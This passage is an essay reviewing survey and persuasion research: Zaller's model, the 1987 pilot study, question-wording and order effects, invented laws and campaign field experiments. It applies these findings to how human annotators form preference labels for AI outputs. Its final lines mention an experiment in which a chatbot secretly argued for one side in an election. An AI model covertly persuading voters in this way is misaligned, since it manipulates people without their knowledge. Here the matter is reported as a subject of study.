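With the quiet message, moderately aware people change most. From low to moderate awareness, reception triples and acceptance falls by less than half, so the share of people who convert (reception times acceptance) rises. From moderate to high awareness, reception rises by only half and acceptance drops to a fifth of its moderate level, so that share falls. If 40% of each group already held the view the message promotes, only the other 60% could convert, and the shares holding it afterwards would be about 50%, 58% and 45%. With the loud message, the peak at moderate awareness disappears because nearly everyone has heard the message and the groups differ only in how much they resist it.

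The best-known evidence for this rule concerns American liberals' views of the Vietnam War between 1964 and 1966, which Zaller (2012) describes in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, his retrospective on the book after twenty years. Moderately informed liberals became more supportive of the war, in line with the more prominent message of the time, while highly informed liberals turned against it as an antiwar message began to emerge. It is hard to see why the two groups would have moved in opposite directions if liberals had simply been reasoning from their values to a position. Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, had already extended the model to two opposing messages to deal with patterns of this kind.

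The model did poorly in a more direct test. *The RAS Model* (Dobrzynska and Blais, 2005) used interviews with 3,609 voters during the 1988 Canadian election campaign, which the parties fought almost entirely over free trade with the United States. As the model predicts, the more aware voters had received the parties' messages more often. Of the most aware third, 65% knew where the parties stood, against 30% of the least aware third. But among voters who had received the messages, the more aware were no better at matching their opinion on free trade to their predispositions.

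Dobrzynska and Blais suggest that a fierce campaign makes the connection plain to everyone who hears the messages. The model can account for this, since Zaller's *Tests of the one-message model* (1992) treats message intensity and issue familiarity as further influences on who changes. Dobrzynska and Blais reply, fairly it seems, that nobody has defined intensity and familiarity tightly, so it is too easy to decide after the event that an issue must have been familiar. Political scientists still build on the model, as in Diermeier and Schnabel's *A Formal Theory of Public Opinion* (2025), but the evidence for the resistance axiom is less secure than the model's reputation suggests.

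### One person, ten considerations

Suppose a person holds six considerations in favour of a policy and four against. If she samples one at random and answers from it, she will say "for" with probability 6/10. If she samples three and goes with the majority, there are 120 possible draws. All three considerations favour the policy in 20 of them and exactly two do in 60, so she will say "for" with probability 80/120, or about 0.67.

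She then hears a speech and accepts two new considerations against the policy.

| | Chance of "for", drawing one | Chance of "for", drawing three |
|---|---|---|
| Before the speech (6 for, 4 against) | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| After it, if all 12 are equally likely to come to mind | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After it, if each new one is twice as likely as an old one | 0.43 | 0.40 |

In the bottom row she usually answers "against", although her considerations are evenly balanced. As the speech fades from memory, her chance of saying "for" should drift back towards 0.50. A poll the day after the speech would record a change of mind, and a poll a month later might record a change back. Zaller and Feldman describe persuasion as a change in the mix of considerations rather than the replacement of one attitude by another. They add that a speaker can sometimes change people's answers just by drawing attention to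 some of the reasons they already have.

A settled view also protects people better when they draw more considerations. Suppose someone holds ten considerations for the policy and none against, then accepts the same two opposing ones from the speech. They will still answer "for" 95% of the time if they draw three considerations, but only 83% of the time if they draw one, even with no extra weight on recent considerations.

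In *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, an early report on the study described below, Zaller and Feldman (1987) tried to work out whether people average over many reasons or answer from just one. They predicted people's answers in a second interview from their answers in the first and the balance of the reasons they had mentioned there. If people average over many reasons, the balance should be the better predictor, because it shows how one-sided a person is. The earlier answer predicted better. Among people whom interviewers had not prompted to reflect beforehand, adding the balance of reasons did not significantly improve the prediction in five of six tests. Zaller and Feldman tentatively concluded that a single dominant consideration usually decides the answer. The later axioms describe answers as averages over sampled considerations, but the sample can be as small as one.

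### The 1987 pilot study

The data came from a pilot for the American National Election Studies. Interviewers telephoned 457 people in May 1987 and interviewed 360 in a second round a month later. They asked whether the government should guarantee jobs and a good standard of living, whether it should provide more or fewer services, and whether it should make special efforts to help Black Americans.

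A random half of the sample answered each question first, and the interviewer then asked what had gone through their minds. Zaller and Feldman call these retrospective probes. For the other half, they used stop-and-think probes, in which the interviewer read the question aloud, asked what came to mind about its main phrases, and then read the question again and took an answer. Coders sorted the remarks by subject into more than 140 categories and recorded which side each one favoured. About three quarters of the remarks clearly favoured one side. Coders disagreed in 10 to 15% of cases.

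Zaller and Feldman counted people as ambivalent if, in either interview or across the two, they gave reasons on both sides, said they were torn, or made a single remark that supported both sides. By this measure, 36 to 48% of the retrospective group were ambivalent, depending on the issue, and about 75% of the stop-and-think group.

The lower figures are probably too low, because people who have just given an answer tend to list the reasons for it. The higher figure may be too high, because the stop-and-think probes asked about both sides in turn, which encourages people to give a reason for each. For instance, one probe asked about the government guaranteeing a good standard of living and then about letting people get ahead on their own. The 1987 report acknowledges that the data can't separate people who are deeply torn from people who mention several ideas because someone asked them to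 talk.

People's remarks matched their answers fairly well. The correlation between the balance of remarks and the answer in the same interview averaged about 0.40 with the stop-and-think probes and 0.70 with the retrospective ones. Combining both interviews raised these to about 0.50 and 0.80. Zaller and Feldman attribute much of the difference between the two types of probe to errors in recording answers. Another likely reason is that the retrospective group was justifying an answer it had already given. This makes the stop-and-think correlation the fairer measure, though Zaller and Feldman acknowledge that even it doesn't prove the remarks caused the answers.

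The model is meant to explain cases like that of one teacher who was interviewed twice. In May, the teacher emphatically wanted more government services and spending, because the country faced a crisis in education and schools badly needed money. In June, the same teacher wanted cuts because government had grown too big, and didn't mention education. The teacher showed no sign of doubt in either interview. It is more plausible that the question brought schools to mind in May and bureaucracy in June than that the teacher answered at random or misunderstood the question.

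The wider results fit that reading. In the retrospective group, people whose remarks over the two interviews split evenly gave the same answer twice 50 to 59% of the time, which is near chance, though there were only 7 to 11 such people for each question. People whose remarks all favored the same side gave the same answer twice 87 to 96% of the time. Zaller and Feldman then measured how much people's remarks conflicted within a single interview, but this barely predicted who would change their answer. Like the teacher, many people whose answers changed had seemed consistent in each interview.

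The stop-and-think probes were also an experiment. If people answer from a sample of considerations, getting them to recall more considerations should make their answers steadier. The gain could be large. For example, someone with eight considerations on one side and two on the other would repeat their answer 68% of the time if they drew one consideration each time, and 88% of the time if they drew three.

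The stop-and-think probes did not make answers steadier. Among the least politically aware, the correlations between first and second answers to the three questions were 0.45, 0.43 and 0.53 with these probes, compared with 0.68, 0.56 and 0.79 with the retrospective ones. Among the most aware, there was no consistent difference. Part of this may be due to the study's design, because only the retrospective version let people say they had no interest in the issue. In that group, 38% of the least aware gave no opinion, compared with 4% in the stop-and-think group, so the retrospective figures leave out many of the people with the weakest views. Among the more aware, general views on social welfare predicted answers about twice as strongly after the stop-and-think probes, which favours the model and can't be explained by this flaw.

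Zaller and Feldman also consider a less comfortable explanation. In experiments by the psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues, asking people to explain their attitudes made those attitudes worse predictors of behaviour, especially among people who knew little about the subject. Wilson attributes this to people thinking of reasons that are easy to put into words, which crowd out their feelings. If so, reflection produces a larger but skewed sample of considerations.

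Zaller and Feldman list 17 regularities as consequences of their model, and the only one they mark as unconfirmed is that thinking harder makes answers more reliable. Researchers had already found many of the others before the model existed, so the failure of a new experiment counts against the model more than one miss in 17 would suggest. The sampling idea explains many known facts with few assumptions, but nobody should rely on its claim about thinking harder.

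### Stored evaluations and opinions that polls miss

A rival theory holds that when people are asked for an opinion, they retrieve an impression they have already formed instead of going through reasons. Zaller and Feldman attribute it to the psychologists Reid Hastie and Bernadette Park, and cite related work by the political scientist Milton Lodge and colleagues. On this view, each time people learn something about a politician, they adjust their overall impression and store it, and they may then forget the fact itself. The reasons they can remember need not match the impression, and in some experiments the two were uncorrelated or even negatively correlated.

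Zaller and Feldman give two replies. The first is that people's remarks did correlate with their answers in the pilot. This is weak, since a stored impression could itself determine which reasons come to mind. The second reply is better: even the strongest advocates of running evaluations had found them only in judgments of people, not of policies. Zaller and Feldman argue that policy issues are too numerous and obscure for anyone to keep a running evaluation of each. The teacher's reversal is also hard to explain by a stored evaluation, which should have been much the same in June as in May.

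Annotators may work under conditions closer to those the rival theory describes. They read an output knowing that they will have to judge it, so they can form an impression as they go. That impression would still be constructed, because it did not exist before they began reading. But if annotators judge this way, the reasons they write down afterwards might be a poor guide to what produced the label.

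Zaller himself raised different problems in 2012. He still thought the core of the model was sound, and pointed to newer evidence that well-informed partisans follow their leaders. For instance, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the budget deficit an important problem under George W. Bush, and less likely to under Barack Obama. But he now thought the book had overstated the importance of the opinions it explains, which are survey statements that political leaders can shape. He cited work by Gabriel Lenz showing that partisans adopt their leaders' positions but give them little weight when they vote.

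The book had also neglected opinions that leaders can't easily shape. Zaller's examples include views on abortion, which in one study correlated at 0.59 over fifteen years, nearly as stable as party identification at 0.63. He thought studies like his own had probably overestimated leaders' influence, because politicians tend to avoid positions they expect voters to reject. Researchers therefore mostly observe attempts at persuasion that had a good chance of working.

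Zaller's last worry is that people can't always tell a pollster what they will think later. In 1988, only 18% of Americans said the United States should send troops if Saudi Arabia needed protection from an Iranian attack. Less than two years later, after Iraq had invaded neighbouring Kuwait, more than 75% favoured sending troops to defend Saudi Arabia. Zaller doubts that respondents in 1988 could have predicted how they would react to a real crisis. Similarly, an annotator who approves financial advice after reading it for two minutes may not be able to predict what they would think of it after following it for a year.

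### Predictions for preference labels

Neither Zaller nor Feldman applied this work to annotators. Extending it to them is an inference that depends on how each part of the model applies when the "issue" is a pair of outputs that nobody has seen before.

Annotators are almost certain to receive what they read, as people are with a loud message, so only resistance can stop them from accepting it. To resist, they need knowledge that connects the message to something they already value. An annotator comparing two explanations of a tax rule has no cue like a party label to make that connection, and even a firm dislike of false statements only helps if they can tell which statements are false.

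The output also supplies the most recent considerations, such as its confident tone, length, layout and arguments, and the annotator may have few older ones. Suppose that a voter has 20 reasons to support a candidate and 5 to oppose her, and that an advert adds 2 more against. If he answers from one reason picked at random, his chance of supporting her falls from 0.80 to 0.74. If an annotator starts with one reason on each side and the output adds two to one side, the chance of choosing the other side falls from 0.50 to 0.25. The voter would probably also have rejected the advert's arguments. The model is therefore consistent with both very small campaign effects and very large effects on annotators.

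Several predictions follow:

1. Labels will look steadier than the views behind them when annotators see the same pair again. Survey respondents search their memories, which can turn up different reasons each time, while an unchanged pair puts the same features in front of the annotator on both occasions. Agreement between the two labels is therefore weaker evidence of a settled view than it would be in a panel study.
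2. Changes in what annotators notice will shift their labels even if the quality of the outputs stays the same. The wording of the question, the order of the outputs and a more confident tone should all have an effect, mostly on pairs where the considerations are closely balanced.
3. Annotators who know least about a subject will be the easiest to sway. There should be no hump in the middle, except with arguments too technical for novices to follow, which they would not have received in Zaller's sense of the word.
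4. Where an output touches on a familiar political dispute, labels will follow the annotator's politics and resist persuasion. An annotator's party should help predict their labels on answers about immigration, but not on poems about goldfish.
5. Annotators' own sense of certainty will be a poor guide to which labels would change on another day, because people like the teacher can be certain both times.
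6. Asking annotators for their reasons before they label will change some labels without making them more reliable, particularly among novices.

The first two predictions depend mainly on the idea that people answer from whatever is salient, which has the most evidence. The third and fourth need the resistance axiom, which did poorly in the Canadian test, and the sixth extends an experiment with a known flaw. The approach would be wrong about annotators if their labels on unfamiliar subjects stayed the same when tone, order and wording changed, which might happen if annotators decide most labels by firm standards.

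Annotators differ from survey respondents mainly in having the object they are judging in front of them. A respondent who forgets about schools while answering a question on public spending has nothing to remind them, but an annotator can reread both outputs, run the code or look up a date. Some labels also have a right answer, unlike opinions on the proper level of government services. A careful annotator can find an arithmetic error in an output regardless of what was on their mind beforehand.

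A constructed answer can be highly accurate when most of the considerations an annotator might sample favour the better output. Suppose nine out of ten do. An annotator who samples one at random will choose the right label 90% of the time, and one who samples three and goes with the majority will always choose it, because at most one of the three can be misleading. The annotator doesn't need a prior view of either output, but does need to be able to see the features that make one better. If the worse output contains an error that only a specialist would spot, a non-specialist will get no consideration from the error but may get several from the fluent, confident prose around it.

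## Survey experiments: question wording, question order and invented issues

Asking the same question twice shows how often people change their answers, but not what would make them change. To find that out, researchers use split-sample experiments. They randomly divide a sample into two halves and give each half a slightly different question, or the same question at a different point in the survey. Because the split is random, the halves should contain much the same mix of opinions. With 600 people in each half, chance alone produces a gap of more than about 6 percentage points only one time in twenty, so a much larger gap almost certainly comes from the change in wording or placement.

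Comparing the two halves of the sample helps with a problem that the panel studies left open. In the purest form of Converse's black-and-white model, the halves should match, because people either hold a fixed view or answer at random with even odds, and neither depends on the wording. If the halves don't match, some people must be reacting to the question itself. A gap of 20 points means that at least 20 in every 100 people would have answered the other version differently. The real number may be higher, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out.

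Because each person sees only one version, researchers can't tell whose answers shifted. They can also ask for people's opinions before the experiment, but people may then stick to what they have just said. In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) tested designs of this kind by rerunning six classic experiments on three samples of Americans. They recommend these designs for most purposes.

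### Reporters, speeches and the word "freedom"

In 1948, pollsters asked Americans whether the United States should admit communist reporters who would send news back to their own countries. When this question came first, 37% said yes. The pollsters first asked another group whether a communist country like Russia should admit American reporters, and most said it should. In that group, 73% then agreed to admit the communist reporters.

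Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, attribute the jump to a norm of even-handedness. Having just claimed a right for their own side, people feel they should grant it to the other. This happens only if people accept the norm, feel differently about the two sides, and haven't thought of the norm before the second question. A similar 1947 experiment asked whether businesses and labour unions should be allowed to contribute to political campaigns. Asking about unions first raised support for business contributions from 14% to 24%, while asking about businesses first lowered support for union contributions from 23% to 16%.

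Stark and colleagues repeated the contributions experiment in ten countries. In a new American sample, question order still changed support by 5 to 6 points. It made no significant difference in Germany, Norway and Sweden, where people felt similarly about both kinds of contribution. This is good evidence for the explanation, because an effect caused by confusion should not depend on how people feel about unions and businesses. It also fits Zaller and Feldman's idea that people answer from a sample of considerations, since the earlier question brings fairness to mind.

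The 36-point jump is not typical, though. A repeat of the reporters experiment in 1980 found a considerably smaller effect. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization?*, describe a later project that ran the experiment on 36 samples, with North Korea or another country in place of the communist bloc. The effect was statistically significant in only 36% of the samples, although it was clear in the pooled data.

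A wording experiment first run in 1941 has replicated more consistently. It asks half the sample whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should forbid them. Not allowing a speech amounts to forbidding it, yet in a 1983 survey the share who would not allow such speeches was about 19 percentage points higher than the share who would forbid them. According to Silber and colleagues, the same effect appeared in all 36 samples of the later project. One explanation is that "forbid" sounds harsher than "not allow", so people who mildly dislike such speeches say no to whichever question they get. They may have a stable opinion that neither answer expresses well.

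Silber and colleagues ran a wording experiment in 11 countries. They asked whether someone who wanted to make a speech against religion should be "allowed to speak" or "allowed the freedom to speak". In an American survey from 1974, adding "the freedom" had raised support from 65.8% to 71.7%. The effect appeared again in the United States, as well as in Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not in the other six countries. It appeared only where freedom was an especially prominent value, so the added words seem to have worked by reminding people of something they already cared about.

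### Opinions on laws that do not exist

In all these experiments, people may already have had some opinion about communists, unions or free speech. George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati ruled that out by asking about a law they had made up. According to a University of Cincinnati news item, *Vanity Fair* (2019), they asked whether the Public Affairs Act of 1975 should be repealed, and a third of respondents gave a definite opinion. Schuman and Presser got a similar result with an agricultural trade act and a monetary control act, which were real but so obscure that hardly anyone could have known of them.

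In both sets of studies, about a third of people gave an opinion when interviewers simply asked the question. When interviewers explicitly told people before asking that they could say they had no opinion, the share who gave one fell by roughly two thirds, to about a tenth.

Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, repeated the experiment in Britain in 2006 with an invented Monetary Control Bill and an invented Agricultural Trade Bill. Their figures were lower, with 15% of people supporting or opposing the monetary bill and 11% the agricultural one. Their question had no explicit "don't know" option, but between a fifth and a quarter of people chose the middle option, "neither support nor oppose". Sturgis and Smith suspect that many of them did so to avoid admitting that they had never heard of the bill. If so, the middle option drew many of the people whom a "no opinion"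 filter would have screened out.

These answers were not random. Schuman and Presser found that people's answers about the obscure acts were related to their confidence in the government. In Britain, people who gave an opinion on the monetary bill favoured it by two to one, while opinion on the agricultural bill was evenly split. Labour supporters were more likely than others to support the agricultural bill, and Sturgis and Smith suggest this may be because they thought it was about aid to poor countries. People apparently guess what an unfamiliar law is about and then apply a view they already hold.

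Answers about invented laws weaken constraint as a test for a settled view. A person's party or trust in government can partly predict their answer, even though they can't have had any opinion of the law. Such an answer can also contain real information about the wrong subject. A pollster who reported public support for the Agricultural Trade Bill might really be measuring attitudes to foreign aid. In the same way, labels from annotators who can't follow two explanations of a tax rule may record little more than which writing style they prefer.

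Sturgis and Smith also looked at who gives such opinions. People who knew more about politics were less likely to give them, though this effect was clear only for the agricultural bill. People who were more interested in politics were more likely to. Each step up the interest scale multiplied the odds of giving an opinion on the agricultural bill by about 2.5, which would raise a 10% chance to about 22%. If annotators behave the same way, their interest in a subject would be a poor substitute for a test of their knowledge.

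### Choosing and pricing

Psychologists who study decisions found a related problem with preferences between simple gambles, where nobody needs to guess what the question means. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered students pairs of bets such as these:

- a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

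The bets are worth almost the same on average: 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95 for the safe bet, and 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94 for the long shot. The students chose one bet from each pair and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Many chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. Of 173 students, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet.

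If choosing and pricing both revealed an existing preference, they should rank the bets the same way, apart from random errors. Such errors would go in both directions, but nearly all of these reversals went the same way. Later work by Slovic, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that most of them happened because people overpriced the long shot. Because a price is an amount of money, people give more weight to the $16 prize when pricing a bet and more weight to the chance of winning when choosing between bets. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic concluded more generally that preferences are "often constructed in the process of elicitation". Annotators' ratings and rankings of the same outputs can conflict in a similar way.

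Economists first suspected that the experiments were careless. David Grether and Charles Plott repeated the study in 1979 with real money and tighter controls, expecting the reversals to vanish, but the reversals remained. In 1996, Plott instead proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have consistent preferences but need practice, incentives and feedback to discover them. On this view, a mistaken first answer to an unfamiliar question reflects inexperience and isn't evidence that the person has no preference.

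Some evidence supports him. In experiments, Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu (1990) traded with people who showed preference reversals, selling them the bet they had overpriced, swapping it for the one they preferred and buying that back for less. After losing money a few times, most people stopped reversing. But people can become consistent without discovering a preference. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden (2003) found that people's bids in repeated auctions drifted towards the prices they had seen in earlier rounds, which suggests that the market partly shaped their preferences.

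Experienced annotators have had plenty of practice, but Plott's argument also requires feedback. A person who labels poems all day may never learn that a label was a mistake by their own standards. If a supervisor corrects labels that depart from the guidelines, annotators should become more consistent, but as in the auctions, they may just be learning what the supervisor wants.

### Do strong opinions resist?

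For decades, survey researchers assumed that people with strong opinions report them and people without make up an answer, so question wording and order should affect only the second group. In *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects*, Krosnick and Schuman (1988) could find only three earlier studies that had tested this assumption, with mixed results.

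Krosnick and Schuman collected 27 split-sample experiments from national telephone surveys between 1974 and 1984. After people had answered one version of a question, interviewers asked how strongly they felt about the issue, how important it was to their vote, or how certain they were. The experimenters then compared the gap between versions among people with strong and weak opinions. These are some of the results:

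| What differed between the versions | Gap among people with stronger opinions (points) | Gap among people with weaker opinions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| "Forbid" or "allow" speeches, 1983 | 17.0 | 18.9 |
| The same, repeated in 1984 | 21.7 | −0.1 |
| Abortion question asked before or after a related one, 1979 | 10.1 | 28.1 |
| The same, repeated in July 1983 | 25.0 | 22.0 |
| Order of two answers about oil supplies, 1982 | 8.9 | 18.3 |
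| Middle option on marijuana penalties, 1976 | 9.5 | 23.2 |

The abortion experiment shows why repetition matters. People were less likely to say that a married woman who wants no more children should be able to have a legal abortion if they had just answered a question about a serious defect in the baby. In 1979, people who were certain of their views shifted far less than others, as expected. Three repeats found no reliable difference between the two groups, and Krosnick and Schuman attributed the first result to chance.

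The oil question's result depends on the scale used. When "it will all be used up" came last, the share choosing it rose from 7.8% to 16.7% among people who were certain of their opinion, and from 28.7% to 47.0% among those who were uncertain. The second rise is twice as large in percentage points, but the odds of choosing that answer rose by similar factors, 2.4 in the certain group and 2.2 in the uncertain one. Krosnick and Schuman compared odds when testing individual experiments, because a group that nearly all agrees has less room to move in one direction. A developer counting labels would reasonably care more about percentage points, which reflect how many answers changed. But even in percentage points, the experiments as a whole don't support the old assumption that weak opinions shift more, since the average difference between strong and weak opinions was only 0.4 points, in the opposite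 direction.

The one consistent exception was the middle option. When a question offered one, people with weak opinions moved to it in larger numbers in all three experiments. This makes sense because strong opinions tend to be extreme, and people with extreme opinions have little reason to choose the middle.

A single question about certainty may be too crude to measure the strength of an opinion, though Krosnick and Schuman point out that measures like theirs do predict whether opinions last and whether they resist persuasion. Measures that were mostly noise should not predict either. They concluded that response effects come from various mental processes, many of which a strong opinion does not prevent.

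Later work qualifies this but does not overturn it. Lavine, Huff and colleagues (1998), in *The Moderating Influence of Attitude Strength on the Susceptibility to Context Effects*, measured attitude strength three weeks before the experiment. On one of two issues, earlier questions affected people with weak opinions more than people with strong ones. In another experiment, strength made a difference when they combined several measures of it, but not when they used a single question. Bassili and Krosnick (2000), in *Do Strength-Related Attitude Properties Determine Susceptibility to Response Effects?*, also combined measures, but found that strength did not reliably protect people across the various response effects. Different aspects of strength mattered for different effects.

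*Carryover effects in attitude surveys* reports that, among 1,174 people questioned on six issues, earlier questions had larger effects on those whose beliefs about an issue were both mixed and important to them. This result is unexpected under the old assumption. These people had many beliefs to base an answer on, but those beliefs supported both sides, much as in Zaller and Feldman's account of ambivalence.

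In *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988) divide answering into four stages: interpreting the question, retrieving relevant beliefs and feelings, forming a judgment, and choosing a reply. These stages help explain why a strong opinion protects people so unevenly. An invented law causes trouble at the first stage, the question about communist reporters at the second, and the choice between "forbid" and "allow" probably at the last. A strong opinion should help most with retrieval, and even there only if the relevant beliefs agree. An anticommunist in 1948 could firmly oppose communist reporters and just as firmly favour fair dealing, so the answer still depended on whether the interviewer had just brought fairness to mind.

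An opinion can be stable for years and resistant to argument, yet still shift with the order of the questions, so "settled" and "constructed" are not two kinds of person or two ends of a single scale. Stability also has several sources. Across five studies and 19 topics, Luttrell and Togans (2021), in *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time*, found that attitudes were more stable when people saw them as moral, even after accounting for how certain people were. Luttrell, Petty and Briñol, in *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability*, say the evidence that certainty predicts stability is mixed.

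The tests can therefore give different results for the same annotator's preference labels. An annotator whose label flips when the developer rewords the question may still have standards, because they may care about both accuracy and kindness, and each wording may bring a different one to mind. The rewording test is still worth running when an annotator is confident. Measures of strength predict resistance to persuasion better than resistance to rewording, so sensitivity to wording is only weak evidence that a persuasive output would change the label.

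### Minimum effort and social acts

Some odd answers may reflect low effort more than opinion. Krosnick's review of the field, *Survey Research* (1999), describes a theory of satisficing, which means doing just enough to produce an acceptable answer. People who satisfice rush through the stages of answering or skip some. They may agree with whatever the interviewer reads out, take the first reasonable option, or pick at random. The theory predicts that people satisfice more when a question is hard, when they are tired or uninterested, and when they have less practice at this kind of thinking.

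Satisficing is a good explanation for the effects of answer order, which Krosnick and Alwin (1987) set out to explain. Someone reading a list can settle for an early option, while someone listening on the telephone remembers the last one best, as with the oil question. Satisficing also fits Jenke and King's finding about rushed respondents. It explains the effects of earlier questions less well, because Stark and colleagues found that education made no difference to those effects, and *Carryover effects in attitude surveys* found that they were larger on issues that mattered to people, where one would expect people to put more effort into answering. A person also has to think a little to notice that fairness to American reporters implies fairness to Russian ones.

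According to the theory, if people choose "no opinion" to save effort, filters that offer it will remove real opinions along with invented ones. *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (2002), by Krosnick and colleagues, reported nine experiments on this. People were most likely to choose the option if they had less education or put in little effort, and when the question came later in the questionnaire. Leaving the option out did not make answers less consistent over time. These findings are hard to reconcile with the results on invented laws, where a filter removed most of the baseless opinions. But a filter may well help more on questions that nobody can have an opinion about, while on ordinary issues it may mostly let people avoid thinking. A developer deciding whether to let annotators answer "can't tell" faces the same trade-off.

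The remedy also depends on which account is right. Shorter shifts should improve the labels if annotators pick the longer output because they are tired late in the day, but rest won't give them a relevant preference if they have none and must construct one.

*How We Do Things with Surveys* objects that all these accounts treat respondents as faulty machines. People also use their answers to show loyalty to a party, for example, or to annoy a researcher they think is biased. In the paper's example, a man is so keen to vote that he crashes his car on the way to the polls, then tells a pollster that he voted. His answer is false, but it may be more accurate than "no" if the pollster is really interested in civic commitment.

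Bishop attributed opinions on his invented act to social pressure, and the British study offers some support for this explanation. Interest in politics was more strongly linked to having an opinion on the agricultural bill when people had to state their interest first. People who had just told an interviewer that they followed politics may have felt obliged to have a view. This is compatible with the evidence that they drew on party loyalties, which could explain which side they took once they felt pressure to answer.

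Annotators also have an audience in the company that pays them. Someone who privately prefers a blunt answer may choose the polite one because they expect the company to want it. That would distort an opinion poll, but it is roughly the job when a developer wants annotators to apply a house standard, provided they guess the standard correctly.

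## Persuasion experiments: familiar candidates and unfamiliar issues

Persuasion experiments give people reasons to change their opinions, whereas rewording a question can change their answers without giving them any new reason. Researchers show an argument, an advert or a leaflet to a randomly chosen group, then compare that group's opinions with those of people who didn't see it. If settled views resist persuasion and constructed answers don't, a message should have little effect on opinions about a famous politician and more on opinions about an obscure proposal.

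### When campaigns change votes

The argument from weak campaigns depends on an estimate that campaign contact has zero effect on how Americans vote in general elections. The estimate comes from *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017), which pooled 40 field experiments on campaigns' letters, phone calls, doorstep visits and adverts, and added nine original studies. In the earlier experiments, contact during the last two months before a general election changed votes by an average of 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter in 800.

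The new studies tested doorstep conversations, which turnout research suggested would have the largest effects. A canvassing organisation recruited voters into online surveys on many subjects, so that participants would not connect the surveys with the visits. Canvassers then made the case for a candidate to some of these voters and had a placebo conversation with the rest. In the experiments that measured opinions close to the 2016 election, the average effect was again indistinguishable from zero. Canvassers spoke to these voters face to face, so a failure to deliver the message cannot explain the result.

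The earlier experiments give quite different estimates for other situations:

| Situation | Average effect (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary elections | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
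| Ballot measures | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

Primary candidates all belong to the same party, and in a ballot measure people vote directly on a proposal, so voters have no party label to follow in either. Only the interval for ballot measures excludes zero, but Kalla and Broockman also treat the effects of early contact and primary campaigns as real, and they have some further evidence. Without one study that they consider exceptional, the estimate for early contact rises to 3.16 points and its interval excludes zero. Their own canvass before a 2015 mayoral primary in Philadelphia raised support for a candidate by about 11 points a week later.

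Two of their studies compare situations more directly. In Ohio, doorstep conversations in late August 2016 raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by about 6 points. That gain had disappeared by election day, and similar conversations in the autumn had no effect. In North Carolina, canvassers argued for presidential and Senate candidates, with no detectable effect, and then offered the same voters leaflets about two other races. The leaflets shifted opinion by about 9 points in a nonpartisan race for the state Supreme Court and by about 4 points in the race for governor, where candidates had party labels. The court estimate is imprecise, and the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

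Kalla and Broockman argue that by election day voters have heard both sides, have kept the information they care about, and can rely on the party label for the rest. Under this explanation, a message could fail because voters resist it out of loyalty or because they already know so much that it makes no difference.

### Loyalty or knowledge

Whether loyalty or knowledge protects voters from persuasion matters for preference labels. If it is loyalty, annotators should be hard to sway on outputs that touch on party politics and easy to sway elsewhere. If it is knowledge, a tax accountant should be hard to sway about tax explanations, whatever their politics, and a novice should be easy to sway.

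The knowledge account treats people as roughly Bayesian, meaning that they combine what they already believe with new evidence and give more weight to whichever is more certain. Suppose a voter rates a candidate's competence at 50 out of 100, and a message suggests that the true figure is 70. One standard version of the rule is:

new rating = old rating + w × (message − old rating), where w = s² / (s² + m²)

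Here s is the voter's uncertainty about the candidate and m is the uncertainty of the message, both expressed as standard deviations. In the invented examples below, m is 20.

| What the voter knows | s | w | New rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal about the candidate | 5 | 0.06 | 51.2 |
| Very little | 20 | 0.50 | 60.0 |
| Very little, apart from the candidate's party | 10 | 0.20 | 54.0 |

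All three voters trust the message equally, and none of them is protecting a party. A loyal partisan would give little weight to a favourable message about the other side, no matter how little they knew about its candidate. The bottom row shows how a party label can weaken a message simply by being informative. The rule can also explain why early effects disappear. If everyone later learns from the news what the canvasser said in August, the voters who missed the canvasser catch up, and the two groups no longer differ.

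Broockman and Kalla (2023), in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small*, used the 2020 presidential election to separate the two accounts, because voters knew much more about Donald Trump than about Joe Biden. They tested hundreds of messages in four survey experiments with 113,742 respondents. Messages for or against Biden changed the margin between the candidates by about 4 points, compared with about 1.5 for messages about Trump. Grossmann (2022) interviewed Kalla about the results in *When Information About Candidates Persuades Voters*.

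Praise for Biden also moved Republicans towards him, and strong Republicans moved about as much as weak ones, which the loyalty account doesn't predict. Specific messages worked better than vague ones. The most effective messages in Biden's favour described his part in the response to Ebola, his record of passing laws with Republican votes and his working-class childhood. Respondents who read criticism of Trump rated him lower on the subject it covered, so they didn't simply refuse to believe it, but their overall opinion of him barely changed.

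This is good evidence that knowledge matters, but the comparison between candidates isn't a clean test. Nobody can randomly assign how much the country knows about a president. People knew more about Trump, but they may also have felt more strongly about him. Kalla accepts that the results come from one election with two unusual candidates, and that loyalty may still play a part. He also warns against taking the effect sizes literally, since people answered moments after seeing the message. The advantage of specific messages is harder to attribute to differences between the candidates, because it appeared for both.

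### Chatbots, candidates and psychedelics

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, December 2025) reports experiments in which people discussed an election with a chatbot that was secretly or openly on one side. The experiments covered both famous candidates and a less familiar proposal.

 

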